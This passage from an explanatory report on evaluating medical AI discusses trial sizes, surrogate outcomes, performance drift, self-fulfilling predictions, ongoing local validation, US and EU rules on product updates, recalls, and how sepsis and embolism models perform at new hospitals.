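Adding patients to a trial without adding clinicians increases the information less than proportionally. With 900 patients per officer and the same ρ, the design effect would be about 6, so ten times as many patients would provide only about 2.5 times as much information. The researchers would need to recruit more officers as well.

These bounds also assume that someone can tell when the AI caused the harm. Often nobody can, because appendicitis missed after bad advice looks like any other missed appendicitis. Researchers then have to compare the rates of bad outcomes in the two groups, which requires many more patients. In the Kenyan control group, about 3.7 patients per 1,000 died or were hospitalised. A trial would need about 90,000 independent patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third increase in that rate, or 135,000 with a design effect of 1.5.

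Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations with a similar result, in which detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. A larger trial with the same entry rules would still exclude people who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a mistake could be especially dangerous.

### Surrogate outcomes and separate stages

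Because deaths and serious injuries are rare, most trials also measure surrogate outcomes, which are easier to observe and supposed to predict patients' health. *AI as an intervention* argues that the final evaluation should measure safety and the outcomes that matter, and that researchers should justify any other measure by its connection to the main outcome.

The Kenyan results show why that connection needs checking. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but treatment failures didn't fall significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, or care may have improved less than the notes did. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the AI's writing.

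Colonoscopy trials have a similar gap. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, which are less likely than large ones to become cancer. The trial didn't measure cancer or deaths. Interval cancers in MASAI are a better surrogate than adenoma detection, since each one is a cancer that screening missed.

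A partial remedy is to measure each stage between the model's error and the harm. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice in 1% of visits, clinicians follow a fifth of that advice, and 5% of the patients affected are seriously injured. The rate of serious injury is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000 visits. To rule out a higher rate by counting injuries, a trial would need 30,000 independent patients and no injuries. A study of 5,000 visits would contain about 50 pieces of dangerous advice, enough to estimate that clinicians follow roughly 11% to 33% of it.

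That study would include only about ten patients whose clinicians followed dangerous advice, far too few to measure how often following it causes injury. The evaluator has to take that last figure from other medical research, such as studies of how often a particular drug interaction is serious. Multiplying the figures for the stages is also valid only if each figure comes from cases like those that reached that stage. If doctors catch 83% of extreme overdoses in a simulation, they may catch far fewer of the real model's subtle errors.

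Measuring individual stages can still show a hospital what to change. In Kenya, the panel's ratings suggest that persuading officers to act on well-founded red alerts might do more good than making the advice slightly more accurate. But harm can also occur outside the stages the evaluator measures. If a nurse spends an hour a day answering alerts, a patient who never triggered one may wait longer for pain relief or miss a check. To detect that harm, the hospital has to compare outcomes for all patients on the ward.

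## How long does a validation result last?

The trial at Penda Health's clinics covered patients who came between April and July 2025 and tested a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Much better language models exist now, clinical officers join and leave, and the mix of illnesses varies with the seasons. Anyone relying on the trial today has to know what has changed since then and which part of the result depended on it.

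Drift means change over time in a model's performance, or in the data and practice it depends on. Some changes happen in patients and their records, and others in the model or in how staff use it. A successful model also changes patients' outcomes, which makes its accuracy harder to measure.

### Changes in patients and records

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) model on more than five million patients every week. CAN is a logistic regression, trained on records from 2016, that estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The VA uses the scores to plan support for high-risk patients and to track the quality of their care. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the December scores of 7.2 million veterans over five years and checked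 whether they had been hospitalized or died by the following March. They counted patients with scores in the top tenth as flagged.

| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of unaffected veterans flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The last row looks like a tiny change, but it corresponds to 18,288 more false flags, an increase of about 4%.

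Nearly all of the fall in PPV came from a drop in hospitalizations among the veterans. The model always flags a tenth of patients, so when fewer are hospitalized, more of its flags are false. Even if sensitivity had stayed the same, PPV would have fallen to 14.4%. The AUROC stayed stable, so an evaluator who tracked only that measure would have missed the decline. The model's calibration, or how well its predicted risks match actual outcomes, got worse for the patients with the highest predicted risk.

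Something other than the COVID-19 pandemic probably contributed to the decline. Kolla and colleagues link it mainly to the pandemic, and they found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. But about two-thirds of the drop in PPV occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and follow-up for the later scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached most American hospitals.

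The decline also affected a measure that VA managers use. The share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit hardly changed, at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but among the veterans who had a visit, the share whom the model had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%. Some of these flags may have been less wrong than they seem, because good palliative care can keep a person out of hospital.

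A change in patients therefore makes the accuracy figures from before launch less reliable, along with any workload estimates based on them. The number of alerts can also rise, because most alerts trigger at a fixed score, unlike CAN, which always flags the same share of patients. Kolla and colleagues cite a study of 24 hospitals in which a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the pandemic. Nurses who could cope with two alerts per shift in a trial may not cope with six.

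A developer can correct for drift by recalibrating the model, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing how it ranks patients. This wouldn't help CAN much, since its flags depend only on the ranking. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining on new data for large, lasting ones. But retraining produces a different model, so the hospital has less reason to rely on its tests of the old one.

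### A new model under the same name

Suppliers often update their products. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis by Li and colleagues (2026) in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates.

The evidence for an update can be narrower than the evidence for the original product. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* gives the example of Transpara, software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. The manufacturer had radiologists read images to test the first version and a later one that added three-dimensional mammograms. For two other versions, which added support for another company's machines, it tested only the software. That may be reasonable for a small change, but it can't show whether radiologists respond to the new version in the same way.

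A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may not know when the supplier replaces the model. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* also found different scores for models with the same name but different release dates, such as the July and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5.

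A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when its version hasn't changed. But this random variation seems to have little effect on overall scores. In *AI in respiratory care*, six models answered 60 two-choice questions a day for a week, and none showed a trend in accuracy. Individual answers could still have changed while the totals stayed steady.

Updating a model makes all earlier test results about its errors less reliable, and it may also change how well staff catch those errors. Staff may have learned where the old version tended to go wrong, but the new one may fail in other places. A more accurate model could also do harm if it makes staff less careful. By the missed-case formula, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would increase the number of missed patients from 13 to about 16 in 200 if the catch rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4.

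A hospital can ask its supplier to keep one version running until local staff have tested the next. It could also run an open model on its own computers, as the Swedish researchers suggest. The hospital would then control updates, but somebody there would have to install them.

### Changes in how staff behave

Staff can change even if the patients and the software don't. They may trust a model more after a year without an obvious mistake, or start closing its alerts unread. New staff may never have worked without it. These changes make a workflow test's findings about how staff handle the model's output less reliable, even if the model stays accurate.

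There is little evidence on how clinicians' behavior and skills change over several years of using AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts became repetitive, but they say the gradual loss of clinical skill is poorly measured. The San Diego evaluation followed nurses for only five months after launch.

Routine data would reveal a decline very slowly. Suppose a hospital's model misses 20 septic patients a year and staff initially catch 80% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, the hospital would need about 80 missed patients from before the change and 80 from after it, or four years of data for each period. Repeating a simulation with deliberately wrong advice every year would be much faster, although staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

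### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

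Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. The table shows how many survive for six months.

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 30 survive | 70 survive | 100 | 0.70 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 20 survive | 70 survive | 110 | 0.75 |

The AUROC is based on pairing each survivor with each patient who died. With everyone treated, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. In 4,900 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranks the two correctly. In another 4,200 pairs, both had the same type of tumour, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70.

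After the hospital starts using the model, 90 patients survive and 110 die, which gives 9,900 pairs of one survivor and one non-survivor. The model ranks 5,600 of these pairs correctly and ties on 3,700. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900, or about 0.75. The AUROC is higher than before, even though ten more patients died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch, and harmful if some group of patients does worse because of it. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting with two groups, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of this setting, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

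Calibration would have given some warning in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But the same gap could appear if patients had arrived sicker. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that even a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for making decisions in this setting, because it hasn't changed anyone's outcome.

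### Successful alerts that make a model look worse

The opposite happens when a model warns of something that staff can prevent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If a nurse follows up with the high-risk patients and keeps them well, the predictions turn out wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 70 would die without extra care. It doesn't flag another 100, of whom 30 die.

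| | Deaths among flagged patients | Deaths among unflagged patients | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flags | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Staff treat flagged patients early | 40 | 30 | 40% | 0.55 |

The flags have saved 30 lives, but the AUROC has fallen almost to the level of guessing. A monitoring team that saw only the last two columns might switch the model off. Retraining it could be just as bad. In the new data, flagged patients die only slightly more often than the others, so a retrained model might stop flagging them. Staff would then stop treating them early, and deaths could return to 70.

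Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a rise in the AUROC is good or bad depends on what doctors did before. If they used to treat nobody and now treat high-risk patients, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If they used to treat everybody and have stopped treating low-risk patients, a rise means benefit and a fall means harm. In practice, most hospitals treat some patients before they install a model, and other things change at the same time, so the direction of the change alone doesn't show whether the model helped. Once people act on a model's predictions, its accuracy after launch is no longer a clean measure of how good it is.

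### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before launch and keep repeating the test. Companies in other industries routinely do this with their machine learning systems. A hospital can start with past records or a silent trial, then use the results to fine-tune the model. Later tests can also cover costs, fairness and disruption to the workflow.

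The case for repeating validation is strong, but Youssef and colleagues don't say how often to test or what result should lead a hospital to withdraw a model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give each stage of the workflow its own measurements, review times and triggers for action. The table below applies their approach to an alert like San Diego's, with invented limits.

| What the hospital logs | When it reviews the log | What would trigger action |
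|---|---|---|
| Missing or late test results, and patients the model can't score | Daily, by software | The data feed fails, or the number of unscored patients doubles |
| Alerts per shift, nurses' replies, and time until someone opens the chart | Monthly, and after changes in staffing | Half of the alerts wait more than an hour |
| Sensitivity and PPV, overall and for different groups of patients | Quarterly, and before each new version | Sensitivity falls below a minimum set in advance |
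| How often staff reject wrong advice in a simulation | Yearly | Staff catch fewer errors than the safety case assumes |
| Deaths, serious incidents and delays in treatment | At once for serious incidents, otherwise quarterly | A serious incident happens twice, or nobody can explain it |

The log should also record the software version that produced each score. The hospital could respond by restricting the alert to certain patients, returning to the previous version or switching the alert off. Sebin and Karaman Sebin let each hospital set the limits.

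The minimum sensitivity could be the level below which staff would do better without the model. In the earlier example, with a catch rate of 0.4, this is about 73%. A hospital that waits until sensitivity has clearly fallen below this level will already have harmed patients, so it makes sense to investigate earlier, at perhaps 80%.

How often a test is worth running depends on the number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 septic patients from before the change and 290 from after it. The two San Diego departments see 290 in about five weeks, but a hospital with ten cases a month would need almost two and a half years. That hospital can still count alerts and missing data every day, which may reveal a broken data feed long before it has enough septic patients for the test.

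Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 unrelated measures every month and investigates any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it can expect one false alarm a month. It should choose a few measures in advance and repeat the test after a surprising result before withdrawing the model, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

### How comparison groups help

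Suppose the death rate among septic patients rises from 10% to 12% after a software update. The new version may be worse, or the hospital may be having a bad flu season. If the hospital updated only half of its wards, it can check whether the death rate also rose in the others. A staged update requires few extra resources, and the hospital can quickly return the updated wards to the old version.

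A comparison group also helps with the problem that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. If nobody acts on the scores of some patients, researchers can use those patients' outcomes to measure how accurate the model still is. Kaiser Permanente did something similar when it calculated scores at hospitals that had not yet started its alert programme. Once every hospital has joined, this is no longer possible. A hospital could then withhold alerts for a small, random share of patients, but this is hard to justify if the hospital already has good evidence that the alerts save lives. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest studying planned downtime, when the software is off anyway.

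The VA began using this version of CAN in January 2019, and hospital admissions and deaths fell that year. Even an imperfect comparison of flagged and unflagged veterans rules out early support for flagged veterans as the main reason. The rate fell by about 24% among veterans the model had not flagged and by only 15% among those it had.

### The cost of repeated testing

The most time-consuming task is finding the patients the model missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, six of the 880 unflagged patients had sepsis. To find 20 such patients in a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 2,900 charts. At ten minutes per chart, that takes about 490 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work, to test one model once. The hospital can save time by searching first for patients who had blood cultures and antibiotics, but it would then overlook septic patients nobody treated.

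Many hospitals probably lack the staff and expertise to test AI frequently. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, cites a survey in which only 29% of respondents using AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and on monitoring them after launch. Requiring frequent tests at every hospital could restrict AI to large university centres, even though small hospitals with few specialists may have the most to gain from it.

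By pooling their results, thirty hospitals with ten septic patients each a month could detect the fall in sensitivity within a month of the change, provided they use the same software version and definition of sepsis. The pooled average could still hide a problem at one hospital. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists in the UK recommends sharing audit findings across hospital networks. It also recommends that departments track how often the AI fails to process a scan and how it affects referrals and follow-up scans. The college's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* tells each department to put one person in charge of monitoring.

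Suppliers could also pay for more of the testing, since they earn money from every hospital that uses the model and European law requires them to monitor it. A hospital would still have to monitor how its own staff use the model, because a supplier can't easily see whether nurses have stopped opening the alerts.

### US rules on changing a product

In the United States, most manufacturers of medical AI must send the FDA a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new notification. But once the FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined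 Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact.

For example, a developer might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year and release the new version only if its sensitivity is at least 80% on recent records from several hospitals. Following such a plan is faster than filing a new application and safer than making an unplanned change. But if the plan tests only the software, a new version can reach a ward without anyone checking how nurses respond to it.

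These plans are a poor fit for many language models. As *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out, the plans require a documented process for training and updates, which suppliers of hosted models often don't reveal. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model can't promise what the next version of that model will be like.

In January 2025, the FDA also published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. An undated FDA list puts the final version on the agency's "B-list" of planned guidance, behind the top priorities. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after launch. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's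 *GenAI*.

Some companies wanted much less review before launch. A petition on behalf of the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the petition to October 2025. The American College of Radiology (ACR) explains that a manufacturer with one cleared product could have launched similar ones without a new 510(k) if it monitored them after launch. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that this would admit entirely new products, including ones with a new design or new data sources, as well as updates to existing ones.

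The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 and pointed manufacturers to change control plans instead. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one reason was that past success is a poor guide to the next product. The FDA had looked at several years of successful applications for one type of software and found that it had put every one on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many came from manufacturers that already had a similar product on the market.

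The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA rejected this because a doctor looking at a mammogram often can't tell whether a flag is false without a biopsy. This is also a good reason for hospitals not to rely on staff to notice drift. A radiologist may overrule an obviously wrong flag but has no way to see that the model now misses one cancer in five instead of one in ten.

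### European rules on changing a product

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Like the FDA's approach, this encourages manufacturers to plan updates in advance.

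An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients, as Youssef and colleagues suggest, should therefore check whether the provider's original assessment covers the fine-tuning.

These requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The new starting date for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to a European Parliament summary. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation containing the delay entered into force on 27 July 2026. The delay also covers hospitals' duty to appoint qualified people to supervise high-risk systems. The details may change again. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for medical AI.

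The medical device rules already require manufacturers to follow up on their products after launch, but how much they must do depends on the product's purpose and risks. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that surveillance has mostly looked for malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, with little systematic checking of whether products remain accurate.

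### Incident reports and recalls

Incident reports are good at revealing visible faults. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study by Lyell and colleagues (2023) of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses.

Recalls reveal similar faults. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of 691 devices, some several times. About three-quarters of the 113 recalls were for software problems, such as wrong drug doses, or scans that got lost or went to several patients. A hospital can check its own systems for the same faults.

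In Ren, Zheng and colleagues' *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), 17 of the 218 products without a clinical performance study were recalled (7.8%), compared with 43 of all 903 devices (4.8%). This doesn't show that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the numbers are small and the products differ in other ways. Devices that combined software with hardware accounted for 29 of the 43 recalled products, so some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected, which a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal.

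A low recall rate is weak evidence that a product is safe. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that recalls came a median of 1.2 years after authorisation, so newer products have had less time to accumulate them. A recall also depends on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it to the software, which is unlikely when a model misses a patient and raises no alert. The 18,288 extra false flags at the VA might never have led to an incident report, since each looked like any other false flag.

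Reports also can't show how often harm occurs unless someone knows how often hospitals use the product. Ten reports about a program that has read a million scans are much less worrying than five about one that has read 10,000, because the second program's reported rate is 50 times higher. That comparison still assumes that staff at both sets of hospitals are equally likely to report a problem. A hospital that encourages reporting will appear more dangerous than one where nobody reports problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore recommend recording how many patients each product has been used on and whether the same problem has happened before.

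## Does the result hold for another hospital, condition or task?

Most hospitals that buy a model took no part in testing it. Some install the same workflow at a new site. Others use the model for a related condition or a different group of patients. A hospital may also move the model to another step of the workflow, for example by letting software that sets the order for reading scans decide which scans nobody reads.

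For the evidence to carry over, four things have to stay roughly the same:

- the inputs, meaning the patients and the data that describe them
- the model's behaviour on those inputs
- the way staff respond to its outputs
- the hospital's capacity to act on them

A new site can change all four at once. A similar condition mainly changes the inputs and the model's behaviour, although staff may also look for that condition less carefully. Moving the model to another step can make the workflow dangerous even if the patients and the model's accuracy stay the same, because it can remove the person who used to catch the errors.

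### Two sepsis models at new hospitals

Sepsis Watch, the model behind Duke's nurse-run dashboard, ranked patients well when researchers tested it in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on the records of 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Two of the departments belong to hospitals and two stand alone. Duke had trained the model on its own patients from 2014 and 2015.

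| Department | AUROC | Sensitivity if PPV is 20% | PPV if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City (hospital) | 0.919 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton (hospital) | 0.906 | 71% | 23% |
| Green (standalone) | 0.960 | 27% | 16% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 0.928 | 61% | 20% |

It is unclear whether the model did better or worse than at Duke, because the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives Duke's AUROC as 0.882 in one test and 0.943 in a later one, but as 0.83 in its discussion.

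Green had the highest AUROC but the lowest sensitivity at a PPV of 20%, probably because sepsis was rarer there. Green could raise its sensitivity from 27% to 60% by accepting about six alerts for each correct one instead of five. The 27% may be an error, though, because the preprint lists more alerts a day at that setting than at the one with 60% sensitivity, when there should be fewer.

The preprint's workload figures for Akron City also conflict. At a PPV of about 20%, it gives seven alerts a day in one place and 29 in another. The department had about 166 visits a day, so if sepsis was as common there as in the whole system, the true number would be about 21. Summa would need to resolve the discrepancy before deciding how many nurses to assign.

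Nobody at Summa acted on the model's scores in this study, so it can't show whether Summa's nurses would respond as Duke's did or whether Summa has enough nurses.

Epic's first sepsis model did badly at two county emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) analysed 145,885 visits from 2023. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%, both even lower than in the earlier independent test of that model. Half of the alerts for septic patients in Houston came after the sepsis had begun.

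Even the 14.7% sensitivity may be too high, because the calculation excludes from the septic group 1,703 septic patients whose alerts were badly timed. Including them would lower sensitivity to 10%. But the paper elsewhere gives 1,126 timely alerts instead of 550, which would raise the 10% to 21%.

Ostermayer and colleagues think the patients were part of the reason. Most were poor, 59% were Hispanic and 26% were Black, so they probably differed from the patients Epic used to develop the model. But the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy by race or income. The researchers also defined sepsis differently than Epic's developers did, so the study can't separate the effect of new patients from that of a new definition.

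### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Changing the definition of a condition can by itself make a model look much better or worse. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They then checked the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. The PPV and warning time below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

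| Definition | Main purpose | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The definitions differ on which patients have sepsis and when it began. With 4.5 hours' warning, a nurse has time to see the alert and call a doctor, but 1.4 hours leaves little time if the nurse takes half an hour to open the chart. Managers therefore need to know which definition another hospital used before they rely on its result.

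The mix of patients matters just as much. By the Sepsis-3 definition, the model's AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. The model could easily rank most of these people below the septic patients, but finding sepsis among people ill enough to be admitted is harder.

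A hospital that wanted alerts only for those admitted patients would need a different threshold too. The best balance was at a score of 9 for all visits but 18 for this group. Even at that threshold, 36% of the group would trigger an alert, and about four in five of those alerts would be false.

### Blood clots on two kinds of scan

When doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, they order a dedicated CT scan, with contrast dye timed to show the lung arteries. Clots also turn up by chance on routine scans of the chest or abdomen. Aidoc sells a separate algorithm for each kind of scan. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both algorithms at the 17 facilities of one academic health system, using scans from April 2023 to April 2025.

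| | Dedicated scans | Routine scans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 30,678 | 37,191 |
| Scans with a clot | 3,279 (10.7%) | 457 (1.2%) |
| Sensitivity in the manufacturer's test | 94.9% | 89.7% |
| Sensitivity in these facilities | 86.8% | 73.5% |
| Specificity in these facilities | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Sensitivity was 13 percentage points lower on routine scans than on dedicated ones, even with an algorithm made for routine scans. The study doesn't show how the algorithm for dedicated scans would perform on routine ones, because each algorithm ran only on the type of scan it was made for.

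The true sensitivities are probably lower. Mansuri and colleagues used radiologists' reports as the correct answers, and the radiologists could see the AI's flags. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, the study counted the patient as having no clot. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the dedicated scans because the images were poor or the report was uncertain.

Several things may explain why the results differed from the manufacturer's. Mansuri and colleagues couldn't confirm that the hospitals ran the version the manufacturer tested, and the FDA cleared a retrained version for dedicated scans in July 2024, partway through the study. The earlier clearance they cite for routine scans covered chest scans, but their data also included abdominal scans.

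The less accurate algorithm could still help more patients. Suppose radiologists working alone find 95% of clots on dedicated scans and 80% on routine ones, where they are usually looking for something else. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's and they accepted every correct flag, their misses per 100 clots would fall from 5 to 0.7 on dedicated scans and from 20 to 5.3 on routine ones. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because small clots are hard for both radiologists and the AI to find.

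### From ordering a queue to ruling out disease

The algorithm for dedicated scans missed about 433 of the 3,279 clots. A radiologist read every scan, so those patients still got a diagnosis, although some may have waited longer for it. If the hospitals had instead used the algorithm to decide which scans to leave unread, nobody would have found those clots on the scans.

Leaving the unflagged scans unread would reduce the catch rate in the missed-case formula to zero, unless some other check found the clots. The usual accuracy figures could still make that decision look safe, because only 1.6% of the unflagged scans contained a clot, giving a negative predictive value of 98.4%.

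The FDA has warned about a similar mistake with software that looks for blocked brain arteries in stroke patients. According to its *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), real-world information suggested that some providers didn't know the software was only for prioritizing cases. It can't rule out a blockage, and some products don't examine every artery. A doctor who treats the lack of a notification as a negative result could miss a stroke that the software wasn't designed to detect.

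Researchers can use past scans to estimate what would happen if AI ruled patients out. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this with 114,229 screening mammograms and Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer. They knew whether a radiologist had called each woman back for more tests and whether she had been diagnosed with cancer within a year.

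| Scores ruled out | Mammograms left unread | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | Cancers radiologists had missed in the other mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or below | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 66 |
| 0.05 or below | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 129 |

With fewer scans to read, radiologists might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. At the lower threshold, they would have to find 30 of the 129 (23%) to make up for the cancers in the unread scans. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 wouldn't make up for the 141 in the unread scans.

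Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the lower threshold would add no missed cancers overall, but this assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had missed, a figure the researchers chose only as an illustration. Other simulations assume that radiologists read the remaining scans exactly as before, which *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) identifies as a key assumption. Neither assumption is a substitute for a trial in which radiologists read only the remaining scans. The MASAI trial didn't test this, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram.

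### Intended use and its limits

A product's intended use is the stated purpose, patients, users and setting for which its maker has tested it or a regulator has authorised it. The 2024 clearance for Aidoc's software covers dedicated scans of people aged 18 or over. The software is cleared to notify trained specialists of suspected clots, but it is not a diagnostic device, and the specialists must still view the full images.

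The evidence for a clearance can be narrower than the intended use. Aidoc tested that version on 499 scans from six US sites and excluded scans with problems such as movement or badly timed contrast. At the facilities that Mansuri and colleagues studied, radiologists described 20% of dedicated scans as too poor for a confident reading. The test therefore gives little evidence of the software's accuracy on a substantial share of real scans. Moving flagged scans up a queue also makes the others wait longer, although the clearance states that the software doesn't lower the priority of any case.

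A manufacturer can submit more evidence to support a wider claim. In February 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Aidoc's other algorithm for any contrast-enhanced images that include the lungs. The earlier version covered only chest scans. Aidoc tested the new version on 498 cases and found a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 91.4%. Because this tested only the model, a hospital adding abdominal scans would still have to check whether the radiologists who read them respond to the flags.

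Clinicians in the United States are allowed to use AI software beyond its intended use, as the trade publication BioWorld notes in its report on the stroke software warning. In its letter, the FDA therefore gave recommendations and asked providers to report problems, but did not ban other uses. The evidence behind the clearance doesn't cover those uses, so a hospital that allows them has to find or produce other evidence. The hospital can also make accidental misuse less likely, for example by stating on the screen that an unflagged scan still needs a full reading.

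A manufacturer's description may also understate what a product does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* considers software that moves scans with suspected brain bleeds up the reading list. The maker describes it as a workflow tool, but the paper argues that regulators should judge such a system by its actual function, since the reading order affects how soon patients get care.

Intended use is harder to define for general-purpose language models. Aidoc's software takes a scan and returns a flag, but a language model can summarise a chart, calculate a dose or explain a biopsy result to a patient, and nobody can test every combination of task, patient and user. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o inside one clinic network's tool, with that tool's instructions and coloured signals, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a doctor pastes the same notes into a public chatbot.

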